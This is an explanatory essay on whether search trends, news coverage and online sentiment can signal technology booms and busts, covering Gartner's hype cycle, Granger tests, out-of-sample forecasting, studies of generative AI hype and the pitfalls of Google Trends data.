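# What search trends and media attention reveal about technology booms and busts

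## Hype, bubbles and what makes an indicator lead or lag

Hype is intense, mostly optimistic publicity for a product or idea, and it usually arrives before anyone knows how well the thing works. The big technology booms of recent decades have all had plenty of it: the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, the crypto booms of the 2010s and 2020s, and the AI boom since 2022. Newspapers covered them heavily, related shares or coins rose steeply, and companies raised and spent a great deal of money. Anyone can count searches, articles and posts within days, long before company accounts appear, so investors and researchers have tried to use the counts as an early warning, above all of a crash. For that to work, the counts have to change before the event and contain information that market prices do not.

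The word "hype" covers at least four things that can move separately. Attention is how much people look at a subject. Sentiment is how favourably or unfavourably they talk about it. Prices are what buyers pay for a share, a coin or a stake in a private company. Real investment is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. When a crypto exchange fails, attention jumps while sentiment plunges. A share price can change in a second, but a data centre takes a year or more to build, so this quarter's spending mostly reflects decisions made several quarters ago.

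A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what later earnings justify, followed by a large fall. Researchers can check this against company accounts, but only once the earnings are in. Not all economists accept this definition. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, Robert Shiller (2014) defined a bubble by its mechanism. News of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the rise, and more people buy, partly out of envy. Shiller did not think a bubble had to burst suddenly, since the American stock market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 were all followed by new booms within about four years. The economist John Cochrane (2013) objected to a spoken version of this definition, saying that it is a theory of bubbles and that a definition ought to name a pattern in the data. The objection seems right, and it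 matters for research on attention, because Shiller's definition assumes that news and talk help cause bubbles, which is what such research needs to test.

### Links that run both ways

If hype drives a boom, it does so through a chain in which newspapers cover an event, readers search for it, some of them buy, the price rises, the rise gets its own coverage, and companies in the field find it easier to raise money, which they spend. Each link could plausibly also run in reverse.

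| Link | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Event and coverage | A launch gets into the news | Companies time and shape launches to suit what the press already likes |
| Coverage and searching | Readers look up what they have read about | Editors commission more on what readers look up |
| Searching and buying | People look up a share, then buy it | Owners of the share look it up to check on it |
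| Buying and prices | Buyers push the price up | A rising price draws in buyers |
| Prices and coverage | A record high makes a story | The story brings in buyers and lifts the price |
| Coverage and fundraising | Investors back companies they keep reading about | A large funding round is news |
| Fundraising and spending | Companies with cash build | Companies with building plans go looking for cash |

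Bitcoin's price and Google searches for it each influenced the other. Garcia, Tessone and colleagues (2014), in *The digital traces of bubbles*, tracked its price, searches, tweets and new users daily up to October 2013. A rise in price tended to bring more searches the next day. More searches brought more tweets and more new users, and both of those brought higher prices. Yet the direct effect of searches on price was negative, and a jump in searches tended to come the day before a fall in price. With the four series on a common scale, the previous day's price change had a weight of 0.386 in the equation for searches, and the previous day's search change had a weight of −0.233 in the equation for price.

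### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of attention to a new technology is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Howard Fosdick (1992) described a similar idea earlier in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, an article for managers of corporate computing departments. He sketched two curves over a technology's life, one for its usability and one for its "publicity velocity", the volume of trade-press articles, conferences, analysts' talks and advertisements about it. Publicity peaked first. DB2, IBM's database program, got its heaviest coverage between its announcement in 1983 and its release in 1985. It became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990, by which time conference speakers had moved on to other topics.

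Fosdick conceded that the article could not verify the curves with numbers and relied on three case histories. It attributed the curves largely to money, since the press needs headlines, vendors need to look current, and analysts (Fosdick was one) earn more from talks on trends than from talks on mature products. Publicity for the operating system UNIX was heaviest when it was unfit for business use, and that publicity pushed vendors to make the improvements that made it suitable.

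Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, noticed a similar pattern in 1995, according to Davidson (2009), in *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of a book that Fenn later co-wrote. Gartner's version has one curve and five phases, which Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report that credits Fosdick in a single sentence in brackets, described roughly like this:

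1. Technology trigger. A breakthrough, a demonstration or a press release draws publicity. Usually there are only prototypes.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. Coverage swells and start-ups use it in their marketing. Products exist but are expensive and awkward, and most companies only watch.
3. Trough of disillusionment. Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and vendors merge or close.
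4. Slope of enlightenment. Second and third versions work better, and users learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this phase often far fewer than 5 per cent of potential users have adopted it.
5. Plateau of productivity. Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30 per cent of the intended users.

Linden and Fenn estimated that the fastest technologies take two to four years to pass through the hype cycle, ordinary ones five to eight years, and the slowest one or two decades. They classed artificial intelligence as a slow technology and also as a "phoenix", one that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment.

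The curve is hard to compare with a share price. In 2003 its vertical axis was labelled "visibility", which is close to attention, but in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Workforce Transformation, 2025* (2025) it represents expectations, which are closer to sentiment. Gartner's analysts also place each technology on the curve by consensus rather than by counting anything, relying mostly on hype in the early phases and giving more weight to maturity and adoption later. Investment has only a minor place in the model. Linden and Fenn thought venture capitalists would do well to buy during the climb to the peak and might sell at the peak, with later investors coming in during the trough, after a "microbubble" had burst and stakes were cheap. If so, some of the funding arrives after attention has gone.

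### Leading, coincident and lagging

An indicator leads if it moves before what it is meant to signal, coincides if it moves at the same time, and lags if it moves afterwards. The invented figures below show a company's share price over eight weeks and three possible versions of weekly searches for the company, with searches scaled so that the busiest week is 100.

| Week | Price | Searches A (leading) | Searches B (coincident) | Searches C (lagging) |
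|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 110 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 130 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| 5 | 150 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| 6 | 140 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| 7 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 8 | 110 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Series A starts to rise in week 2 and peaks in week 4, each time a week ahead of the price. With all eight weeks visible, it is clearly the best series to use. But in week 4 nobody knows that searches have peaked. The first sign comes in week 5, when A falls to 80 while the price is still rising. Someone who sold on that fall would have sold at the peak here, but would have done badly in any boom where searches dip for a week and then keep rising.

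Series C only repeats what the price did a week earlier. But its two biggest jumps, in weeks 5 and 6, each come a week before the price falls, so a careless analyst could present it as a crash warning. The spacing of the data also matters, since a series that leads by a day will look coincident in weekly figures.

### The Granger test

Comparing peaks by eye is unreliable with long, noisy series, so the usual alternative is a test that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. It checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past values provide.

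The first step is usually to work with changes instead of levels, because two series that both wander often look related when they are not. Udny Yule showed in 1926 that standard tests find a connection between unrelated random walks (series that move by a fresh random step each time) more than 70 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent (Hendry and Teräsvirta, *Clive Granger*, 2013).

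Next, predict this week's price change, Δp(t), from the price changes of, say, the two weeks before:

Δp(t) = a + b₁Δp(t−1) + b₂Δp(t−2) + error

Then fit a second model that also includes the last two changes in searches, Δs:

Δp(t) = a + b₁Δp(t−1) + b₂Δp(t−2) + c₁Δs(t−1) + c₂Δs(t−2) + error

Square the errors of each model and add them up. The second total can never be larger than the first, because the second model could always set c₁ and c₂ to zero. A smaller total therefore proves little, and the test compares the improvement with what luck would produce. Suppose there are 105 weeks of data and the totals are 500 and 450. The statistic, F, divides the improvement per added term by the remaining error per spare observation (105 weeks less the five numbers the model had to estimate):

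F = [(500 − 450) ÷ 2] ÷ [450 ÷ 100] ≈ 5.6

If past searches did not help predict the price, F would exceed about 3.1 only one time in twenty. F is higher than that in this example, so searches "Granger-cause" the price. The last step is to swap the two series and run the test again, and the test often passes in both directions.

EViews' *Granger Causality*, a manual page for a statistics program, describes the test as measuring "precedence and information content", which one series can have without causing the other. Sales of Christmas cards rise before every Christmas without causing it. Similarly, people look up a company in the days before a scheduled results announcement, so if the shares then jump, the searches will have come first. A common cause can also affect one series sooner than another. A technical breakthrough shows up in searches within hours, while a private company's valuation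 may change only when it next raises money. Searches could then pass the test as a predictor of that valuation even if they influenced no investors.

Leaving out a variable can distort the result in either direction. Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that adding variables can reverse a finding. In the Bitcoin data, Garcia and colleagues saw the influence of tweets on price clearly only when they modelled all four series together. Comparisons of two series at a time missed it.

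### Forecasts on fresh data

Granger was disappointed, Hendry and Teräsvirta write, that researchers mostly ran the test on the same data they had used to fit their models. Granger had meant it as a contest between real forecasts. An out-of-sample test is such a contest: fit the model on data up to last month, forecast this month, record the error, move on a month and repeat. A common way of scoring it comes from Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*:

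Out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

The benchmark forecasts that the next return will equal the average of all past returns. If the model's squared errors add up to 98 and the benchmark's to 100, the score is 0.02, or 2 per cent. A score of zero means the two did equally well. A negative score means the benchmark did better, and it has no lower limit.

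Scores for share returns are tiny, as they should be. Shiller argued that if returns were easy to forecast from day to day, anyone could get rich within a year or so by trading on the forecasts. Campbell and Thompson forecast the American stock market a year ahead from measures such as dividends relative to prices. Once they had ruled out forecasts that made no economic sense, their better predictors scored 2 per cent or more, and they calculated that even scores this small are worth money to an investor. Many published predictors do worse. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 predictors proposed in earlier papers. More than a third no longer worked even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample.

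The test can also be too harsh. In the late 1990s share prices were so high relative to dividends and earnings that the standard models forecast extraordinarily low returns. Those returns did not arrive until the early 2000s, so the forecasts looked wrong for several years. The working-paper version of the same study, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008), adds that even a variable with a real and stable link to returns is quite likely to forecast poorly for a long period. A signal's success or failure during a single boom is therefore weak evidence of whether it is useful.

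### Beating the price

Beating the average of past returns is too easy a test for forecasts based on searches or headlines. Searches follow prices, so a model that uses them may beat that average slightly just because searches reflect earlier price moves, which are already public. A fairer benchmark is a forecast from past prices alone.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014), in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, compared Google search data with past returns by running the same trading program on the large American companies in the S&P 100 index and changing only its inputs. The program earned 0.169% a week with past returns, 0.183% with search data and 0.171% with both. These differences were well within what chance could produce. If the search data had held information that past returns lacked, using both should have clearly beaten using past returns alone,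 but it earned almost the same.

The same study shows how easily a worthless signal can look good. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed used searches for the names of 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games to trade a fund that tracks the American stock market. Searches for the game Moon Patrol produced a t-statistic of 2.7, where anything beyond about 2 normally counts as significant. The best of the finance words from an earlier study reached 2.0. Among 400 irrelevant words, about twenty should pass that threshold by luck, and a researcher who reports only those can make chance results look like evidence.

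There are three questions to ask of any signal: whether it moves first, whether it adds anything to what prices already show, and how often it is wrong. The third is easy to forget when a chart marks only the successes. In the Bitcoin data, three of the four largest daily falls in price came the day after one of the eight largest jumps in searching, but the other five jumps were not followed the next day by any of those falls.

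## Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Many companies and investors read the hype cycle as a forecast. If a technology has just passed its peak, they expect a slump and then a recovery, a reading that helps people selling a disappointing product. David Gerard, a longstanding critic of cryptocurrencies, complains that promoters of Bitcoin and blockchain (the shared ledger that Bitcoin runs on) use the curve to excuse failure, as if a slump showed that success comes next. That would follow only if most technologies that disappoint later recover, and if the technology has been placed correctly on the curve.

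### How a technology gets its place

Gartner's analysts have said in interviews that they place technologies on the hype cycle by consensus. The analyst responsible for each technology draws on vendors' briefings, conversations with customers, estimates of market penetration, press coverage and sometimes Google Trends data, then proposes a position and defends it to colleagues. Fifty or sixty people may argue over a single chart. One analyst described the final position as a judgement call.

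Some of Gartner's habits make its charts poor evidence about how technologies behave. Analysts dislike moving a technology backwards because that would amount to admitting a mistake, so if they have moved one too far forward, they tend to leave it there until the market catches up. They sometimes move one back anyway. On the AI chart, they moved edge AI (which runs on local devices instead of in data centres) and cloud AI services forward in 2023 and back in 2024. But if technologies nearly always move forward, the charts will show progress whether or not there was any. Gartner has also started dropping technologies from at least some charts after three years to make room for new ones. By Gartner's own estimate, an ordinary technology takes five to eight years to get through the cycle, so it would be dropped before it finished.

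The charts may also affect how technologies fare. Analysts said that vendors sometimes alter their plans to suit a new position on the chart, and that some big American banks had used the charts to help decide how to spend their innovation budgets. If a technology does well after Gartner moves it up the slope, some of the success may be due to the move.

### What the curve would have to get right

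Gartner's 2003 report is the best source for a testable version of the hype cycle. In it, Linden and Fenn wrote of an expectation that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, and they gave numbers for the speed of that progress and for the levels of adoption. A fair test could record each technology and its expected speed when it first appears on a chart, then later count how many rose, fell and recovered in that order and on time. It could then compare the hype cycle's accuracy with that of a simpler forecast, such as that interest in a new technology rises once and then fades for good.

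The trouble is that Linden and Fenn also allowed for a great many exceptions:

| Type of technology | What happens to it | An example from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Skips the peak and the trough | Instant messaging |
| Phoenix | Goes round the cycle repeatedly | Biometrics |
| Ghost | Works, but too few people want it | Video on demand |
| Embedded | Disappears into other products | Push technology |
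| Split | Breaks into several technologies | Grid computing |
| Extinct | Loses to a rival before the plateau | VoxML, a language for voice services |

With all of these exceptions allowed, it is hard to think of a history that would contradict the model. This would be less of a problem if analysts had to identify the exceptions beforehand, but Linden and Fenn conceded that the technologies that move through the cycle fastest are difficult to detect in advance.

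Changing names also make it harder to count the technologies that follow the cycle. Video on demand had faded from view by 2003. Six years later, "internet TV" was at the peak, with the streaming service Hulu as the example, according to Comms Business' *Gartner's 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies*. A researcher could count this as one technology with two peaks or as a failure followed by an unrelated success.

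The curve also combines two different things, since Linden and Fenn attributed its first hump mainly to the media and its later climb mainly to better products and wider adoption. They added that publicity usually disappears once a technology is fully mature. So the number of news articles about a completely successful technology could peak, fall and stay low, while the number of users might rise throughout. Neither count alone would trace the curve, even if Gartner were right about both halves.

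### What became of the technologies on the charts

Few academic studies have tested whether technologies follow the hype cycle. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, compiled Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009 and tracked the technologies from year to year. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles. They found "incongruences" connected with Gartner's reports, and suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life cycle, without assuming Gartner's version. The two papers share an author and the same energy reports, so they should count as one test, and seven years is a short time to watch a power technology mature.

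Individual technologies sometimes fit the hype cycle. Searches for hybrid cars rose and then fell back after the cars had been introduced and begun to sell, as in the cycle's early peak. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) presents a mathematical model in which a technology that comes out of science produces a curve like Gartner's. The model qualitatively matched publications on organic light-emitting diodes, the technology behind many phone screens. According to the paper's introduction, however, researchers had so far had little success in verifying the hype cycle. A few well-chosen cases are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because interest in almost anything new rises and then falls back somewhat.

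In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle charts, found none, and wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. He started with the first chart, published in 1995. Of the technologies on it, object-oriented programming had since become commonplace and emergent computing had disappeared. Speech recognition looked nearly mature in 1995 but took decades longer, and Linden and Fenn still placed its desktop version in the trough in 2003.

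Mullany traced Gartner's charts since 2000 and found that few technologies passed through a recognisable cycle and that Gartner had missed most of the important ones in their early years. The famous example is the smartphone, which Gerard notes first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, apparently without ever having had a peak. Mullany came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" and said people think otherwise because they are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

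The Economist estimated in August 2024 that about a fifth of technologies complete the hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If the technologies that recover are the same ones that complete the cycle, then about 50 of every 100 technologies fall into the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 do not. The other 50 never enter it, perhaps because they catch on smoothly or never catch on at all.

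These counts probably understate the curve's success somewhat. Gartner's best-known chart, for emerging technologies, was one of 75 it published in 2010, so a technology that disappears from it may have moved to another chart or been renamed. I would still be surprised if including such cases raised the share from a fifth to "most".

One study appears to support the hype cycle. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025), Kaivo-Oja and colleagues (2020) found that most of the 151 emerging technologies they studied went through all five stages. But the study relied on Gartner's own charts for 2008 to 2017. Gartner's analysts expect technologies to move along the curve and rarely move one back, so their charts will show that pattern.

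### Two readings of generative AI

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) follows the hype cycle. It ought to be an easier case, because there is so much data on the public's reaction to it.

Truong collected tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft Office Copilot and scored their tone with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average score rose to about 0.37 around 30 days after ChatGPT's release, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later, and levelled off at about 0.27 by the third month. Truong matches these movements to the phases of Gartner's hype cycle (peak, trough, slope and plateau) and concludes that the data validate the model.

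The average fell by only 0.13 from top to bottom on a scale two points long, then recovered 0.03. The holidays may also have affected the results. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so day 30 fell on 30 December, when many tweets on any subject contain cheerful words. Truong has no comparison series, such as the tone of tweets in general, to separate disappointment with ChatGPT from the end of the holidays. The mix of products also changed during the study, since Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023.

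Even if the dip was real, it fits Gartner's model poorly. The whole cycle would have taken about 100 days, while Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for their fastest technologies, which skip the peak and trough anyway. Truong's reading also conflicts with Gartner's own placement of generative AI. Truong has it settling onto the plateau in March 2023, but Gartner put it only just past the peak in August 2024.

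Truong also sorted the tweets into 28 emotions and matched the emotions to the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of grief that runs from shock and denial to acceptance. Truong put joy, pride and admiration under "shock" and relief under "denial", apparently because those emotions peaked in the first month. If emotions were assigned to stages by when they peaked, they would follow the curve's order whatever people felt.

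*Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, 2026) checks Gartner's verdict using public data that anyone could collect again. It tracks venture capital investment, start-up creation, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide media coverage. According to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, media coverage fluctuated but overall growth was strong. Web traffic dipped in 2023. The researchers suspect that interest weakened between May and September because students were on holiday, citing summer and winter breaks in the United States, China and Europe.

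The summer half of that explanation is plausible, but winter breaks can hardly account for a dip between May and September. One summer of data is not enough to distinguish school holidays from declining interest. If students caused the dip, it should recur every summer and be deepest in countries where students make up a larger share of users. Researchers could test for recurrence by comparing each summer's traffic with the average of the spring before and the autumn after. Without such checks, they could interpret the 2023 dip as either a hype-cycle trough or a school holiday, depending on which they preferred.

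Much of the disagreement comes from when each study's data end. Suppose a chatbot's monthly visits are 20, 60, 100, 90, 80, 85, 110, 140, 180 and 220. The first six months show a rise, a peak, a fall and the start of a recovery, which looks like the early part of a hype cycle, but all ten months show growth with a temporary dip. Truong's data ended after about three months, while Mora-López and colleagues had enough data to see traffic recover.

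The rest of the difference comes from what they measured. Truong measured sentiment, while Mora-López and colleagues measured mainly attention and investment. In Truong's own data, the number of tweets began to recover after day 30, just as their tone was getting worse. Similarly, someone who searches for ChatGPT to complain about it still adds to the search count. Some indicators are also slow to fall. Esade cites the rising number of AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, but a company usually stays on that list until it fails, is sold or raises money at a lower price. Investors could therefore lose enthusiasm some time before the number dropped.

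Mora-López and colleagues call their work exploratory rather than confirmatory, which seems right. They show that several public measures of interest and money kept growing through a period when Gartner reported disillusionment, but this doesn't rule out that some people were disillusioned.

Another set of posts casts further doubt on Truong's smooth curve. Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi collected 200,000 posts from X, formerly Twitter, covering the first five months after ChatGPT's launch. They found "an unusual event" that did not follow the usual patterns, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026). Some people dismissed the tool as nonsense while others called it revolutionary. An average score could be the same for such a divided crowd as for one in which everybody is mildly pleased.

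### Gartner's verdict on generative AI

Gartner first put generative AI on its emerging-technologies chart in 2020, two years before most people had heard of it. By August 2024 it was past the peak, as BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported. Gartner's 2025 chart for artificial intelligence showed it moving down towards the trough. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough of Disillusionment* (2025) quotes the reasons. Organisations spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, yet fewer than 30 per cent of the people in charge of AI said their chief executives were happy with the return. Less experienced organisations struggled to find suitable uses, and more experienced ones struggled to hire.

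That is decent evidence that corporate buyers were disappointed, but in Gartner's trough investors also pull back, except where the surviving producers improve their products. Investment in generative AI rose instead. When Gartner moved it past the peak, the firm said that investment in AI had "reached a new high", as 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting 'Trough of Disillusionment'* reported. Esade cites figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, showing that AI remained among the largest recipients of venture capital throughout 2025 and into 2026. Anyone who took the 2024 or 2025 placement as a sign that funding would soon collapse would have been wrong.

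In *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a Gartner presenter said that AI technologies were moving through the cycle unusually fast, partly because of all the investment. But if heavy investment speeds a technology into the trough, the trough is no longer a period when investors leave, and the label is much less useful to them.

Gartner's choice of categories also matters here. In 2025 it listed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps instead of answering one question, separately from generative AI and placed them at the peak. Most agents run on the same language models as generative AI chatbots. The generative AI label therefore moved down the curve while a newer label for much the same technology rose, and a search index for "generative AI" could fall even as overall interest in these models grew.

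Mora-López and colleagues suggest that the mismatch also arose because companies released generative AI to individuals, free of charge, before most businesses had decided what to do with it. Gartner's customers are organisations. A technology could well be in the trough for a finance department that cannot show a return on its pilot project, but nowhere near it for the department's staff, who use a chatbot every day.

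### The curve as buying advice

One defence of the hype cycle is that these tests miss its purpose, which is to help companies decide when to adopt a technology, and that a rough picture might be good enough for that. Gartner presents the charts as help in managing a technology "within the context of your specific business goals", and Linden and Fenn's main lesson was that companies should not buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore it because it no longer is. Gartner sorts its customers by appetite for risk. Aggressive companies may adopt early, while cautious ones should usually wait for others to find the problems.

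Jackie Fenn has said in interviews that a company should pursue a technology that is valuable to it even when that technology is in the trough, and should not rush to invest at the peak just because everyone else is. This is sensible advice, but a company can follow it without knowing where a technology is on the curve. Gartner's analysts also give advice that depends on the technology's position, such as telling cautious clients to avoid most early technologies. That advice is worth paying for only if the position helps predict what will happen next.

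We can use old hype cycle charts to roughly check whether technologies follow the cycle. The 2009 list of technologies at the peak comes from Comms Business, and the 2010 list comes from an article by Paul Boughton in an engineering magazine.

| At the peak | Year | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 2009 | Became a standard way to run business software |
| E-books | 2009 | Took a lasting share of book sales |
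| Internet TV | 2009 | Became a main way of watching television |
| Media tablets | 2010 | Sold in the hundreds of millions |
| Private cloud computing | 2010 | Became common in large companies |
| 3D televisions | 2010 | The main manufacturers had given up by 2017 |

Five of the six technologies at the peak lasted, but their position there did not distinguish them from the one that didn't. The sample is small and favours successes, because the announcements name technologies that readers will recognise, out of the 1,650 that Gartner assessed in 2009 and the 1,800 it assessed in 2010. Even when a technology lasted, early buyers may have paid too much for poor first versions.

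Cloud computing is probably the best example of the hype cycle. After the 2009 peak, a Gartner analyst quoted in WHYY's *Believe the hype* saw "negative hype" about it, and it then recovered strongly. But the slump was mostly in what people said about it. Businesses kept buying more cloud computing throughout, and a company that waited because of the bad publicity would have fallen behind its competitors.

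If only four in ten technologies recover, as The Economist estimates, a company that buys in the trough will profit on average only if the gain from a success is more than one and a half times the loss from a failure (0.4 × gain > 0.6 × loss). That is possible, especially if vendors cut prices. But all troughs look alike on the chart, so to do better than four in ten, a buyer needs to know something about the particular technology, such as whether anyone already relies on it for real work.

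## How search interest, news coverage and online mood are measured

Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle by judgement. Researchers who want numbers instead usually start with Google Trends, a free website that charts searches for a word or subject since 2004. The chart shows an estimated share of searches, scaled from 0 to 100, rather than a count, and it can rise or fall even when interest in the subject has not changed.

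### From searches to an index

Google describes the method in its help pages. It works roughly like this:

1. Google takes a sample of the searches people made in the chosen place and period, because the full record is too big to process quickly.
2. It drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time, and shows a 0 for terms that very few people searched for.
3. For each day, week or month, it divides the searches for the term by all searches.
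4. It sets the highest of these shares to 100 and scales the others in proportion.
5. It rounds the results to whole numbers.

Because the index is a share, it can fall while searches rise. In this invented example, searches for a technology grow by half while all searches double:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the technology | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All searches | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
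| Share | 0.1% | 0.075% |
| Index | 100 | 75 |

Search shares are useful for comparing places or periods with different numbers of internet users, but they don't show whether more people looked up the technology.

Rounding barely affects scores near 100 but makes small ones imprecise. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a guide for psychologists, note that scores of 1 and 2 might stand for 1.4 and 1.6, which are nearly equal, or for 0.6 and 2.4, where one is four times the other. Technology booms make this worse because one huge peak shrinks all the earlier scores. Suppose a term's monthly share of searches is 2, 3 and then 4 per million, which gives an index of 50, 75 and 100. If the share jumps to 400 per million in the fourth month, the earlier scores fall to 1 or less, and the chart no longer shows that interest had doubled.

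The same rescaling can spoil a test of a trading rule. Nobody could have followed a rule such as "sell when the index reaches 100" at the time, because the 100 on a downloaded chart marks a peak that could only be identified later. A fair test has to recalculate the index for each week from the data available that week.

Long daily series are also hard to build. Google gives daily figures for windows of up to 270 days, weekly figures for up to five years and monthly figures beyond that, so getting daily figures for a whole boom means downloading overlapping windows and joining them. Suppose the same day scores 80 in one window and 2 in the next, which has a much higher peak. Multiplying the later window by 40 puts both on one scale. But the 2 is rounded and could stand for anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from 32 to 53, and the error affects every figure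 in the later window. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed give coarse rounding as one reason why members of an online trading forum could not reproduce a well-known result about searches and share prices until the original data were released.

### Why two downloads disagree

Google draws a new sample of searches every day, so the same request can return different numbers on Monday and Tuesday. The effect is largest for rare terms. If a week's sample contains 25 searches for a term, chance typically moves that count by about 5 (the square root of 25), or 20 per cent. With 2,500 searches, chance moves it by about 50, or 2 per cent. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and these too affect rare terms most.

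Downloads of the same Google Trends series can differ widely, even for fairly ordinary terms. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) downloaded data on searches for "GDP growth" from 2009 to 2019 three times each for Brazil and the United States. The correlations between downloads were only 0.50 to 0.56 for Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 for the United States, and one of the Brazilian series peaked on a different date from the others. Averages of seven downloads agreed much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95.

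Moon and Barlev downloaded American Google search data on six days and measured how closely the downloads agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Series without any zeros averaged 0.95. Series in which up to a tenth of the values were zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than half zeros averaged 0.06, which makes them useless. They recommend treating a zero as missing data, because too few people searched to pass Google's privacy threshold. The same period may show a zero in one day's download and a high score in the next.

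The index for a common search term such as "ChatGPT" should be fairly stable, but a technology's name is rarely searched at the start of its boom, when an early warning would be most useful. Averaging several downloads makes the index more reliable. However, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) note in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that Google stores each day's results for 24 hours, so collecting seven separate samples takes about a week, which is too slow for trading on the previous day's searches.

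Few researchers have checked whether their Google Trends results change from one download to the next. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, reviewed 360 studies from before 2022 and found that 7 per cent had used more than one download. The review left out studies that forecast share returns, so the figure for finance may be different. *Reliability of Google Trends* compared searches in Italian regions with COVID-19 infections and found that the download date could substantially change the correlation. A link between searches and share prices could also depend on the day the data were downloaded.

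### What people meant by a search

Google Trends can look up a subject as a search term or as a topic. A search term covers all searches containing the chosen words, whatever people meant by them, so "Gemini" covers both the star sign and Google's AI model. A topic is a group of searches that Google judges to be about the same thing, including misspellings and searches in other languages. Google recommends using topics where possible.

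Google's search topics are not always reliable. Moon and Barlev re-examined a study that had ranked the lion as the most popular animal topic on Google. Searches for the lion topic had jumped on 21 July 2011, the day after Apple released a version of its Mac operating system called Lion. Up to June 2011, the tiger was ahead. British searches on the topic of boredom leapt on 5 June 2023 because "ennui" was the answer to that day's Wordle, a word puzzle. The weather topic seemed to leave out the Spanish words for weather, so most Spanish-speaking countries appeared to have no interest in it. A worldwide series for artificial intelligence could have similar gaps. Google does not publish the searches that make up a topic, so outsiders can only look for clues in the lists of related searches.

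### Changes at Google

Google also changes how it collects the data. It marks some of the changes on its charts, including ones in 2011, 2016 and 2022, but doesn't explain them in detail. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) compares data on 421 subjects in 30 countries, downloaded from a version of the service for health researchers before and after one such change. For 2019 to 2021 the old and new figures had a typical correlation of about 0.96, but for early 2022 it was only 0.26, and the new figures were mostly higher. Anyone comparing 2021 with 2022 could mistake the effect of the new sampling method for a surge of interest. Djorno and colleagues found another sudden shift at the start of 2024, when the number of zeros in their data rose by 40 per cent.

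In July 2025 Google announced an API for Google Trends that should solve some of these problems (Google, 2025). It lets a program fetch the data directly and keeps the same scale from one request to the next, so adding a new week no longer changes the old values. Researchers can also combine many terms without the joining procedure described above. The API still reports shares instead of counts, so the technology in the example would still appear to lose a quarter of its interest. Google did not announce any change to the sampling.

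Google's API covers only the latest 1,800 days. In December 2026, that goes back to about the start of 2022, which includes the AI boom since ChatGPT but not the crypto peaks of 2017 and 2021. Google was still taking applications for a test version of the API in August 2026, so most researchers still depend on the website.

### When people ask a chatbot instead

People now ask chatbots some of the questions they once typed into Google. The effect on the index depends on which searches disappear. If chatbots took a tenth of searches on every subject, each subject's share of searches would stay the same. But suppose they took a tenth of all searches and 30 per cent of searches about a particular technology, because the people who follow it use chatbots more than most people do. The technology's share would go from 1,000 in a million to 700 in 900,000, and the index would fall from 100 to 78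 even though interest had not fallen.

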